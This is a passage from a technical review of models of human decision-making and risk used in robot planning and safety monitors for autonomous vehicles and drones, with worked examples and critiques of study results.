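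Kwon and colleagues drew 30 samples of the parameters for each model. Their significance test for the better fit on the 50-person survey has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the number of samples, not the number of people. The test therefore shows that the fitting procedure reliably favoured the risk-aware model on these answers, but not that another 50 people would answer the same way.

Prospect theory by itself also does not predict that people will choose the stable tower. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical values, people treat a 20 percent chance as if it were 26 percent, so the unstable tower is worth 15.7 to them and the stable one 14.0. The theory would predict the stable tower if the exponent $a$ were below about 0.81 instead of 0.88. Choosing the stable tower may not be a bias at all, because the unstable tower is the better bet only if it stands more than 19 percent of the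 time, and people in the survey had to estimate this from five videos in which it stood once.

The risk-aware model can be fitted to either choice, so it should be tested on choices that weren't used to fit it. Kwon and colleagues ran such a test. Seventeen people played two maze games. They knew the rewards in each maze, but there was a 5 percent chance that they were in a second version with different rewards. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model's predictions were significantly better overall.

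The mazes also show that a bias towards caution can't explain people's choices on its own. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 people chose a 5 percent chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, over a certain 2. In another choice, 15 of the 17 took about 0.9 for certain over a path that usually paid 1.6 but had a 5 percent chance of costing 10, even though the risky path was worth slightly more on average. People would make both choices if they overweighted a 5 percent chance, as Tversky and Kahneman's typical values predict.

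This is the best evidence that the parameters carry over, but only from one maze to another for the same person. In the driving study, the fitted distortions differed between the two levels of risk, although the theory assumes that each person has one set of parameters for both. Kwon and colleagues' robot also needs the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. A robot arm can learn from experience how often a tower falls, but a robot car can't easily learn how much being late matters to a particular stranger.

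### Risk felt through a handle

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, applied the theory to a task in which the person holds the robot. Ten people at the University of Melbourne had half a second to move a handle to a target 25 cm away. The robot either helped or pushed the handle sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, which ranged from 10 to 90 percent. Before each start, people could relax or press in the opposite direction in case the push came. The push was set at 80 percent of the greatest force they could comfortably hold, so resisting it took effort.

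Five people nearly always guarded against the push. One explained, "I trust myself more than the robot". The other five guarded more often as the chance of a push rose. When it was 10 percent, most of them guarded less than 10 percent of the time, and when it was 90 percent, more than half of them guarded over 90 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues read this as underestimating small chances and overestimating large ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in prospect theory.

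These people may have judged the chances correctly. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and the effort of guarding subtracts 1. A noisily rational person with a beta of 5 who reads the screen correctly would guard 2 percent of the time when it shows a 10 percent chance and 98 percent of the time when it shows a 90 percent chance.

Lin and colleagues found that prospect theory fitted their data about as well as a logistic regression. In this task, a logistic regression has the same formula as a noisily rational person who knows the true probabilities and dislikes effort, so prospect theory, with four parameters, did no better than noisy rationality, with two. The estimates of how people distort probabilities changed a lot with the starting values of the fit, and for six of the ten people, one of these estimates ended at the lowest value allowed. Ten people are too few to rule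 out prospect theory, but the clearest difference in the study was between individuals, and a controller tuned to the average of the two groups would not describe either group.

### Newer traffic models and robots that learn risk attitudes

Prospect theory is now an established way to model drivers. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write that it makes driving styles interpretable, because a test engineer can turn a cautious simulated driver into a bold one by changing a parameter with a psychological meaning. But they also note that the parameters are hard to estimate from driving data, and that applications mostly cover single decisions and leave out timing.

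A driver who makes the right choice too late can still crash. Rahmani and colleagues point to drift-diffusion models, in which a driver gathers noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold for one of two actions. For decisions about whether a gap in traffic is large enough, these models reproduce the full spread of drivers' response times, including the rare late ones.

Some traffic models still use noisy rationality. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a lane-changing model built on quantal response equilibrium as a more realistic account of merging, because it captures the variability of drivers' behaviour as well as the average. A noisy-rational model may be all a planner needs when the outcomes are fairly certain or one action is clearly better, and one parameter is much easier to estimate during a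 brief encounter than six.

A robot can also try to learn a person's attitude to risk while working with them. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, do this with a prospect-theory model. Their agent coordinated better with simulated partners of unknown risk attitude, and was more predictable, than an agent that assumed a rational partner.

Misjudged risk also distorts what a robot learns about people's aims. Suppose someone treats a 5 percent chance of being bumped by a delivery robot as though it were 12 percent. A robot that assumes they judge the chance correctly will infer that they mind being bumped about two and a half times as much as they do. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for robots that move among people and learn from which of two outcomes a person prefers. In preliminary experiments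 with preferences from risk-sensitive users, a learner based on prospect theory recovered rewards that led to much better decisions than those recovered by a learner based on expected reward.

### Players who are both cautious and noisy

Prospect theory describes one person facing given chances. In a game, those chances depend on the other player, who may also be cautious and noisy. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, define an equilibrium for such players, which they call a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Player 1 chooses the strategy $\pi_1$ that solves

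$$\min_{\pi_1}\ \max_{p}\ \big[-R_1(\pi_1,p)-D(p,\pi_2)\big]+\varepsilon_1\,\nu(\pi_1)$$

Here $R_1$ is player 1's expected reward if the other player follows $p$ instead of their actual strategy $\pi_2$. As in Velasevic and colleagues' robust controller, an imagined adversary picks $p$, and $D$ penalizes it for straying from $\pi_2$. The last term penalizes player 1 for playing too predictably, and $\varepsilon_1$ sets how noisy this makes the player. At the equilibrium, each player's strategy solves this problem given the other's.

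In the single-lane bridge game, suppose the other driver swerves 90 percent of the time. On average, going straight and swerving are both worth −0.1. With a standard choice of $D$ and the risk-aversion level $\tau$ at 0.5, a cautious driver values going straight at

$$-\frac{1}{0.5}\ln\left(0.9\,e^{-0.5\times1}+0.1\,e^{0.5\times10}\right)\approx-5.5$$

and swerving at only −0.13, so this driver will almost always swerve unless they are very noisy.

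Dragan objected that a full game is intractable to solve. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that their equilibrium can be computed tractably, whatever the rewards, if the players are risk-averse and noisy enough. With the same $D$ and one particular form of noise, their condition for two players is $(\varepsilon_1\tau_1)(\varepsilon_2\tau_2)\ge1$, so the more cautious the players are, the less noisy they need to be. When the condition holds, players can reach the equilibrium by learning from repeated play.

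*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the method to two-player games with no fixed end, as long as the players discount the future enough. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) argues that noisy responses also leave a single equilibrium that changes smoothly with the rewards. A robot would then not have to guess which equilibrium the person has in mind, but only if the responses are noisy enough. In the bridge example, players who almost never make mistakes still have an equilibrium near each of the lopsided ones.

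As evidence that people behave this way, Mazumdar and colleagues show that their equilibrium can match average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1 percent, with parameters that satisfy their condition. However, they choose four parameters separately for each game, two for caution and two for noise, and average play in a game with two actions per player consists of only two numbers.

On 12 of those games, the model in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) fits people's choices more closely than ordinary quantal response equilibrium does. It adds another kind of flexibility by allowing players' choices to be correlated and the amount of error to differ between actions. The average error falls from 0.0093 to 0.0040, measured on the scale in Kwon and colleagues' study but without the logarithm. Both errors are small, so ordinary quantal response equilibrium already described play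 in these games well.

There is even less evidence about the safety of risk-averse equilibria. Mazumdar and colleagues tested theirs on the laboratory data and in gridworlds, simple simulations in which players move between squares, so their results concern prediction and computation, not collisions with people. Players in the model can undervalue a gamble but never value it above its average payoff, so the model can't explain why most people in the maze chased the 25 points. At the second yellow light, it would wrongly predict that the driver will probably stop, as noisy rationality does.

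## A safety monitor that checks whether the driver is following the game

In most of the earlier cases, the robot's planner relies on the model of the person, so errors in the model lead to errors in the plan. A safety monitor is a separate layer that lets the planner drive until just before the car reaches a state from which a crash may become unavoidable, then takes over. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that is less cautious while the other driver behaves as a game-theoretic model predicts, and more cautious when the driver stops doing so.

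### Working backwards from a crash

The monitor uses reachability analysis. The designer first lists the collision states, such as those in which two cars overlap. The computer then works backward from these to find every state from which the driver could force a collision within a chosen time horizon, whatever the robot did. These states form the unsafe set. The monitor lets the planner act freely outside this set, but replaces the planner's action at the edge with the one that best avoids a collision.

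Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance between the cars in state $x$, with zero or less meaning a collision, and let $V(x)$ be the smallest distance they will reach if the robot does its best to stay clear and the driver does their best to hit it. In discrete time,

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}V(x')\Big\}$$

where $x'$ is the next state. The smallest distance is either the present one or the smallest one still to come. Tian and colleagues use the continuous-time version, the Hamilton-Jacobi condition:

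$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u_R\in U_R}\ \min_{u_H\in U_H}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_H,u_R),\ \ \ell(x)-V\Big\}=0$$

Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes, so $\nabla V\cdot f$ is how fast the cars' motion raises or lowers $V$. The robot picks the action in $U_R$ that maximizes this rate, and the driver picks the action in $U_H$ that minimizes it. The unsafe set is every state where $V\le 0$. Because the game is zero-sum, the designer needs to know what the driver can do but not what they want.

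Suppose a robot car has just entered a single-lane roundabout, and a driver behind is closing on it at 4 metres per second. The robot can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared and the driver at up to 4. Over a 2-second horizon, the driver could gain $4\times2+\tfrac12\times1\times2^2=10$ metres even if the robot accelerated as hard as possible, so any gap of 10 metres or less is unsafe.

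Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, compare working backwards with working forwards, which means computing everywhere the person could go and keeping the robot out. That region grows quickly with time because the calculation doesn't account for the robot's ability to react. Working backwards assumes that if the other car swerves, the robot can swerve too, so it rules out fewer states. The backward calculation is slow, but the computer does it in advance and stores the results in a table that the car can read almost instantly.

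Leung and colleagues also limit how far the override departs from the original plan. Near the edge of the unsafe set, several actions usually keep the car safe, so their controller picks the one closest to that plan. They tested it on a full-scale car in manoeuvres where two cars start side by side and have to swap lanes. It was safer than following the plan alone. It was also about as safe as a controller that switched to the best evasive action, and it drove more smoothly.

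### The price of guarding against everything

The 10-metre gap is necessary only if the driver might accelerate as hard as the car allows. A driver who is making room won't do that, but the calculation still requires the same gap. In Tian and colleagues' simulated roundabout, a monitor that guarded against every physically possible action by the driver overrode the planner in 23 percent of time steps, even though the driver was cooperating. In one run it made the robot abandon a merge that the driver had slowed down to allow.

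Engineers still use the full set. For example, *DualShield* (2026) describes a planner for interactive driving that computes the full set against the worst manoeuvres available to the other car. The caution comes from $U_H$, the actions the driver may take. Tian and colleagues keep the zero-sum game but shrink $U_H$.

### Leading or following into the roundabout

To decide which actions to keep, the monitor uses a second, general-sum game, in which the driver may be the follower, as Sadigh's merging car assumed, or the leader. In both roles the driver is noisily rational:

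$$P(\mathbf{u}_H)\ \propto\ \begin{cases}\exp\big(\beta R_H(\mathbf{u}_H,\mathbf{u}_R)\big) & \text{follower}\\ \exp\big(\beta R_H(\mathbf{u}_H,\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H))\big) & \text{leader}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_R^*(\mathbf{u}_H)$ is the robot's best response. The driver's reward covers speed, comfort, staying on the path, progress and avoiding collisions, with weights that Tian and colleagues learned from recorded driving.

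The robot doesn't know the driver's role $\lambda$ or rationality parameter $\beta$, so it keeps a joint belief over both, with 0.1, 1 and 20 as the possible values of $\beta$. It compares the last 2 seconds of driving, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H$, with what each combination predicts:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\lambda,\beta)\ \propto\ P(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_H\mid\lambda,\beta)\;b_{\text{old}}(\lambda,\beta)$$

It then averages the predictions over this belief and discards every future trajectory whose probability is 0.001 or less. From the rest, it takes the highest and lowest acceleration and the sharpest turn each way. These limits replace $U_H$ in the Hamilton-Jacobi condition. To save time, the robot looks up the matching unsafe set in a precomputed bank.

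If the driver in the example seems to be a follower who will brake at 1 metre per second squared or more, then once the robot accelerates, the closing speed falls by at least 4 metres per second every second. The driver gets at most 2 metres closer, so the smallest safe gap drops from 10 metres to just over 2.

The rationality parameter also measures how well the model fits. If neither role explains what the driver does, the belief moves towards a $\beta$ of 0.1, at which the model predicts almost random choices. Few trajectories are then improbable enough to discard, so the limits widen towards what the car can physically do.

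### Cooperative, noisy and distracted drivers

Tian and colleagues simulated three kinds of driver. The modelled driver plays the game rationally, the noisy driver plays it imperfectly, and the unmodelled driver holds the controls constant, as a distracted person might. Each row of the table covers 20 encounters.

| Scenario | Driver | Time steps overridden, full set | Time steps overridden, adjusted set | Gain in robot's reward |
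|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Modelled | 23.3% | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8% | 7.3% | 18.3% |
| Roundabout | Unmodelled | 42.1% | 41.7% | 0.1% |
| Motorway lane change | Modelled | 28.3% | 9.2% | 24.3% |
| Motorway lane change | Noisy | 43.2% | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| Motorway lane change | Unmodelled | 64.8% | 62.3% | 0.1% |

No car collided when either monitor was in use. But each row covers only 20 encounters, and a true collision rate of 14 percent would still produce no collisions in 20 encounters one time in twenty.

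The adjusted monitor intervened much less than the full one with drivers who fitted the model, and almost as often with drivers who didn't. When Tian and colleagues removed the check on $\beta$, so that the robot inferred only the driver's role, the monitor overrode the planner in just 11 percent of time steps with the unmodelled driver, and the robot collided in 25 percent of encounters. When they kept the check but used a model in which the driver ignores the robot, cooperative drivers seemed irrational, and the monitor intervened as often as if it had used the full set.

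They also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. For comparison, they computed the unsafe set in hindsight, from the actions the other driver actually took in the next 2 seconds. On average, the adjusted set was larger than this hindsight set. It was much smaller than the full set and flagged significantly fewer encounters as unsafe. Real drivers sometimes entered even the hindsight set, because the calculation assumes the other driver could take the most dangerous of those actions at any moment.

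The replay is good evidence that the full set raises many false alarms, but weaker evidence about missed dangers. An average above the yardstick doesn't rule out moments when the adjusted set was too small, and neither recorded driver could react to the monitor.

### Safe against whom?

Outside the adjusted set, the robot can avoid a collision for the next 2 seconds if the driver stays within the limits the monitor kept, but it has no guarantee if the driver goes beyond them. The cutoff of 0.001 doesn't limit the total risk, because it applies to each trajectory separately. Three hundred discarded trajectories with a probability of 0.0009 each would add up to 27 percent, although many of them might still fall within the limits set by the kept trajectories.

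The unmodelled driver in the simulations is a fairly easy test, because a driver who holds the controls constant looks wrong from the start. A driver who yields at first and then presses on at the critical moment is more dangerous. Suppose yielding is worth 1 more to the driver than pressing on, and the robot initially gives the three values of $\beta$ equal probability. After 18 observations of yielding, the predicted chance that the driver presses on falls below 0.001, and the monitor stops guarding against it.

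If the driver then presses on once, the predicted chance of their doing so again rises to 27 percent, and the action returns to the set. But by then the robot may have let the gap shrink to 6 metres, which is safe only if the driver brakes. If the driver accelerates fully, they hit the robot in 1.3 seconds even if it responds perfectly from the first instant, so restoring the action to the set comes too late. Detection also takes longer than in this example, because the robot judges the past 2 seconds of driving as a whole, and a sudden burst of acceleration at first makes up only a small part of that time.

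A designer can at least calculate how long the robot might stay wrong about a person's intent. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) applies reachability analysis to the robot's belief, treating the person's actions as the control inputs. This gives the longest time a person with a given intent could keep the robot from becoming 90 percent sure of that intent. A person allowed to do anything could hide their intent for a very long time, so the designer has to assume a limit on how misleading they can be.

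Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with a contingency planner for a car turning left while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. When the car began by treating both possibilities as equally likely and committed to one after a third of a second, the two cars overlapped by an average of 0.76 metres at their closest. When it waited for the worst-case learning time, they stayed 0.55 metres apart on average, and the car still got closer to its goal than one that guarded against both possibilities throughout. The calculation assumes that the driver's intent does not change.

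Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, adjust the driver's assumed limits in the other direction. Their car starts with a guess at the range of accelerations a driver will use and enlarges it whenever the driver goes outside it. The car also keeps a backup path clear of everywhere the driver could go using accelerations in that range. The proof of safety in normal driving requires the time between enlargements to be longer than the planning horizon, so a surprising action invalidates the proof just when the car needs it. A designer can avoid this by starting with the worst-case range, but then the car is as cautious as before.

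### Planning for what the robot will believe next

After each update, Tian and colleagues' monitor computes the unsafe set assuming the driver's limits will stay the same for the next 2 seconds. If the belief changes, the set can grow to include a car that was outside it a moment before. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes safety over the robot's belief as well as the cars' positions, so the calculation includes how the belief may change.

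In their main example, a robot car meets someone crossing a road, who may be on foot or riding a Segway. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction across the road, and a Segway rider at up to 8 but only one way. The robot has a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type $\theta$ and guards against the actions $U_\theta$ of every type whose probability is at least a threshold $\epsilon$:

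$$\widehat U_H(x,b)=\bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon}U_\theta(x)$$

Leaving out the requirement that the car also reach its destination, the safety condition becomes

$$V(x,b)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H\in\widehat U_H(x,b)}V(x',b')\Big\}$$

The person's action now changes both the next state $x'$ and the robot's next belief $b'$. The imagined opponent can therefore mislead the robot early to trap it later, and the robot can plan to expose the deception.

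In one simulation, the person switched between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. The car steered left, and the person moved to block it in a way that only a pedestrian would. Since a pedestrian couldn't get back fast enough, the car turned right and passed in front. The robot's calculation also allows for a type to come back into consideration after its probability has fallen below the threshold, so the car keeps enough room to cope if evidence for that type builds up.

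The proof assumes that the robot already gives a probability of at least $\epsilon$ to some type that could do whatever the person does next. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. Under this assumption, someone the robot has classed as a pedestrian can't suddenly move at Segway speed without first doing something that raises the probability of the Segway type back to at least $\epsilon$. Lowering $\epsilon$ makes the assumption easier to satisfy, and when $\epsilon$ is zero the robot always guards against every type.

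Hu and colleagues tested the method on a small version of the problem, which they could solve almost exactly, and a large version, which needed neural networks. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which the car hit the person or left the road.

| Simulated person | Guards against the likeliest type only | Drops unlikely types for good | Guards against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
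| Small problem, assumption holds | 11.0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small problem, assumption broken | 16.4 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Large problem, adversary, assumption holds | 40.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Large problem, adversary, assumption broken | 62.5 | 51.3 | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| Large problem, noisily rational person | 10.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

In the small problem, while the assumption held, the method was as safe as guarding against every type, and the car finished in 4.7 seconds instead of 6.3. The threshold was 20 percent. When people took actions that the robot had considered as little as 5 percent likely, the method lost most of its advantage over simply dropping unlikely types. In the large problem, breaking the assumption raised the failure rate from 5.7 to 36.4 percent, more than four times the rate for the car that guarded against every type.

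That adversary had learned to cause crashes, which few pedestrians want to do. The noisily rational person, who walks somewhere a bit erratically, is probably closer to a real pedestrian, and the Deception Game did best with that person by a wide margin. The car that guarded against every type crashed or failed to get past that person within 10 seconds in more than half of the runs. Even when the assumption holds, the 5.7 percent shows that the proof doesn't apply to the neural networks, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

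### A pedestrian who turns back

Hu and colleagues also show an encounter in which a pedestrian breaks the assumption. The robot starts out 92 percent sure that the person won't cross. It gives eight other destinations 1 percent each and leaves them out of its calculation because they fall below a 5 percent threshold. As the person sets off across the road, the destinations on the far side gain probability and return to the calculation. By 6 seconds, the robot has dropped all the destinations on the side the person is leaving. The person then abruptly turns back towards that side, which the robot had ruled out.

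The robot quickly restored those destinations, moved cautiously and got past without a collision. In the same encounter, the car that guarded only against the most likely type hit the person at 6.2 seconds, and the car that permanently dropped unlikely types hit them at 6.7 seconds. The car that guarded against everything stopped and was still stuck after 10 seconds.

Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness in practice to people who break the assumption. It does show that the car can avoid a crash after a violation if it still has room. But in the large test, a deliberate adversary who could break the assumption caused a failure in more than a third of runs.

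### Measuring how often the robot guesses wrong

One of the same researchers later dropped the assumption and measured the failures instead. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) ran 20,000 simulated crossings against a fixed adversary. The robot's inference failed in 475 runs, meaning the person acted outside the limits it had inferred. Of those runs, 338 (71 percent) ended in a crash or with the car off the road, compared with about 0.5 percent of the runs in which the inference held.

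From all 438 failures, Hu calculates that the car is safe in at least 97.3 percent of such encounters, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the sample was misleadingly good. He then trained a classifier to predict, at the start of an encounter, whether the inference would hold throughout. It rejected about 5 percent of starting situations, in which the car would hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious monitor. Of 20,000 crossings that it accepted, 107 failed, which raises the lower bound to 99.2 percent. The inference had still gone wrong in 101 of those 107.

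This guarantee is statistical and covers encounters drawn from the same distribution, with a person who follows the same policy as the simulated adversary. Hu argues that less aggressive people should cause no more failures than this adversary did, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The method also assumes that the monitor's interventions don't change the distribution of encounters, but people who learn how the car behaves could change it.

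### Is the person paying attention?

A low $\beta$ tells Tian and colleagues' robot that the driver doesn't fit the model but not why. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2023), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, have the robot estimate one particular reason, which is that the person is doing nothing to avoid a collision. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, extend this to movement in two dimensions and test it on a real robot. The modelled person minimises

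$$\text{distance to goal}+\text{effort}+a\,w\,e^{-k\,\times\,\text{distance to robot}}$$

where $w$ and $k$ set how strongly and from how far away the person avoids the robot. The number $a$, called the danger awareness coefficient, is 1 for a "concerned" person and 0 for an "unconcerned" one, who walks as though the robot weren't there. Only $a$ is unknown. The robot is given the person's goal, their weights and how far ahead they plan.

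The robot estimates $a$ using Bayes' rule. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh assume that half of a person's actions are deliberate and half are random choices among 25 possible velocities. An action that only an unconcerned person would choose deliberately therefore has a probability of 52 percent if the person is unconcerned and 2 percent if they aren't. If the robot starts by treating both possibilities as equally likely, one such observation, which takes half a second, raises the probability that the person is unconcerned to 96 percent. But a person who is far away walks straight towards their goal whether or not they are paying attention, so the robot can tell which only once they are close enough for their attention to affect what they do.

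In the experiment, a small wheeled robot and a person moved towards each other. The robot correctly distinguished concerned from unconcerned behaviour, and by the researchers' measure it strayed 62 percent further from its shortest path when the person was unconcerned. It plans so that the chance of a collision stays below 5 percent at each of the next five steps, but the chance over all five could still exceed 20 percent. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues say that this kind of planning gives no formal safety guarantee.

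Their earlier version also lets a car warn the person when it predicts that the risk is too high. They simulated 1,000 pedestrians. Half were concerned, a quarter stayed unconcerned, and a quarter were unaware of the car until it warned them. The warning cut full stops by about 70 percent and slowdowns by about 90 percent. These figures depend on the assumed mix of people, and the unaware pedestrians responded because the researchers had programmed them to.

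In level-k terms, an unconcerned person is a level-0 player and a concerned one is a level-1 player. A level-2 player, who expects the car to give way, walks on as a level-0 player would, so the robot gives both the same coefficient. But a warning should help only the person who hasn't noticed the car. Someone who has seen the car and expects it to stop may take the warning as proof that the car has detected them.

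## A drone that plans for the worst a person might do, within limits

A monitor that guards against fewer actions when a person seems predictable can fail if the person suddenly acts unpredictably. In *Safe Interaction via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, Christie and Losey (2025) describe a drone that circles a room where someone is working. It plans for the action by the person that would be worst for the drone, regardless of what the person wants. If it planned for every possible action, the drone would have to keep moving away from the person, so the designer limits how far the person's assumed actions can differ from a prediction.

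### Who commits first

The drone's cost $J$ grows with its distance from the goal, its effort and its closeness to the person. It depends on the drone's planned actions $u$ and the person's actions $w$. The imagined person tries to make $J$ as large as possible, so the game is zero-sum. It has two values:

$$\underline V=\max_{w}\,\min_{u}\,J(u,w),\qquad \overline V=\min_{u}\,\max_{w}\,J(u,w)$$

The lower value $\underline V$ is the drone's cost when the person commits to a path and the drone replies, and the upper value $\overline V$ is its cost when the drone commits and the person replies. Suppose the drone has to get past a table that a person is walking towards. The entries are the drone's costs.

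| | Person goes left | Person goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Drone goes left | 10 | 0 |
| Drone goes right | 0 | 10 |
| Drone waits | 4 | 4 |

If the person commits first, the drone takes the other side, so the lower value is 0. If the drone commits first, either side could lead to a cost of 10, so it should wait, and the upper value is 4. A real drone can't see the person's path in advance, so if it planned for the lower value, it would be counting on a cost of 0 that no single plan can guarantee.

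In the first version of the paper, Christie and Losey said that the game had a unique Nash equilibrium and tried to find it. In a 2026 revision, they point out that the game's upper and lower values may differ when the motion is nonlinear and the costs aren't quadratic, as with robot arms. They now aim for the upper value, treating the robot as a Stackelberg leader and assuming that the follower picks the reply that hurts the robot most.

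This upper value is somewhat pessimistic because it is calculated as if the drone had to follow a fixed list of actions. In fact, the drone can replan at every step and respond to what the person has done. The reachability calculations used to find unsafe sets account for such responses, but they become too slow when the state has many dimensions.

### A first guess and a random search

To find a plan quickly, the computer first replaces the real problem with a linear-quadratic game, like the ones in shared control but zero-sum. In this simplified game the two values are equal, and a pair of coupled Riccati equations gives the solution. The computer uses the resulting gains only in simulation, to produce a starting path for each side. It then improves both paths on the original problem by random search.

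The search has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop makes random changes to the person's path and keeps those that raise the drone's cost. It also keeps a change that lowers the cost by $d$ with probability $e^{-\beta d}$, so that it doesn't get stuck on a path that is only slightly worse for the drone than its neighbours. (This $\beta$ is a setting of the search, not the person's rationality parameter.) With $\beta$ at 1, the loop keeps a change that lowers the cost by 2 about 14 percent of the time. After a fixed number of tries, the outer loop makes one random change to the drone's path and applies the same rule in reverse, favouring lower costs. The two loops then repeat.

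Christie and Losey argue that this method does at least as well as the linear-quadratic guess and, in the best case, converges towards the ideal policy. If the real problem is linear-quadratic, the first guess is the solution. Otherwise, in their 2025 argument, they assume that $\beta$ is infinitely large, so the search accepts only improvements. It then moves towards the equilibrium, or stays at the first guess if that is a local optimum. But this search can't escape any local optimum it reaches, and one with a lower $\beta$ never fully settles.

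A change that looks like an improvement can also make the worst case worse. In the 2025 algorithm, the outer loop tests each change to the drone's path only against the path the inner loop has just found for the person. Suppose the drone plans to wait, and the inner loop has the person going left. If the drone went right instead, its cost against that path would fall from 4 to 0, so the search accepts the change. If the search stops there, the drone's worst-case cost has risen from 4 to 10. More rounds would reveal the problem, but a robot has to act after a limited number of them.

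Even an exact solution would not guarantee safety. In the driving simulation, the penalty for being close to the person is finite even when the two are in the same place. The robot weighs this penalty against its distance from the goal, so a plan with the lowest worst-case cost can still include a collision.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a fallback policy for robots with too many dimensions for exact methods, together with an adversary that learns to make the robot fail. Training happens before the robot meets anyone, but it converges only to a local solution, so the fallback may not protect against an attack that the adversary never learned.

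### Faster than its rivals, and safer around 24 people

Christie and Losey compared their method with two linear-quadratic approximations and an exact solver in three simulated settings, with 100 runs in each. In the simplest, two points moved on a plane, and all the methods reached similar costs, as expected for a linear-quadratic problem. In the driving and robot-arm settings, the new method achieved lower costs than both approximations, and it was the fastest method in all three settings. The exact solver took more than an hour on the driving problem and couldn't handle the robot-arm problem, which has a 26-dimensional state.

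The simulated people were noisily rational, had goals of their own, and expected the robot to repeat its last action. None of them was trying to make the robot perform worse, so the simulations test how it performs around ordinary, slightly erratic people, not whether it finds the worst case.

In the user study, 24 people each built a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room. The blocks were at three stations along the edges, so people kept crossing the drone's path. Each person spent five minutes with the new method and five with the better of the two approximations, without knowing which was which. Christie and Losey counted a collision whenever the drone came within half a metre of the person.

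The new method led to significantly fewer collisions, and people rated it as significantly safer and more attentive. They also tended to find it more predictable, but this difference fell just short of significance. According to the revised paper's introduction, the method completes tasks more quickly. But each session lasted a fixed five minutes, so the study counted the drone's laps instead of measuring completion time. The drone flew more laps with the new method, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.14$).

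The paper reports $F(2,86)=4.16$ with $p<0.001$ for collisions, but that $F$ value gives a $p$ of about 0.02. The reported $p$ would be right if 4.16 were a $t$ statistic. The 86 degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated several measurements from the same person as independent, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

### The limit is a prediction too

The designer's limit applies to the person's whole path. If $\hat w_t$ is the action that the robot predicts at step $t$, the search considers only paths that satisfy

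$$\sum_t\lVert w_t-\hat w_t\rVert^2\le\lambda$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot relies entirely on its prediction, and as $\lambda$ grows, it plans for almost anything people might do. In simulations with one to ten people, a larger $\lambda$ led to fewer collisions and longer routes.

Suppose the drone plans one second ahead in ten steps, and predicts that a person will walk towards its path at 1.0 metre per second. With $\lambda$ at 3.6, the imagined person can go 0.6 metres per second faster than predicted at every step, and so cover at most 1.6 metres. The drone needs the full second to get out of the way and has to stay half a metre from the person, so it crosses if the person is at least 2.1 metres away. If a person at that distance breaks into a run at 2.5 metres per second, they come within half a metre of the drone after 0.64 seconds and reach it after 0.84. Replanning doesn't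 help, because the drone is already leaving as fast as it can.

A limit of 1.6 metres per second is realistic. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the industrial specification ISO/TS 15066 assumes this speed when a robot can't measure how fast a person is moving, or 2.0 metres per second when the robot and person are less than half a metre apart. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, 22 people walking in a corridor with a robot averaged 1.00 metre per second, with a spread of 0.15. Hardly anyone would walk at 1.6, which is above that average by four times the spread, but the walking measurements can't be used to estimate how often people run.

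A person can also exceed the limit at an ordinary walking pace. Suppose the drone predicts that someone will keep walking away from it at 1.0 metre per second, and plans to pass close behind them. With the same $\lambda$, the imagined person can come back by at most 9 centimetres at any point in that second. A worker who turns round for a forgotten block comes back a metre. This departure from the prediction totals 40, more than eleven times the limit. The industrial rule allows for this because it assumes a speed and does not predict direction.

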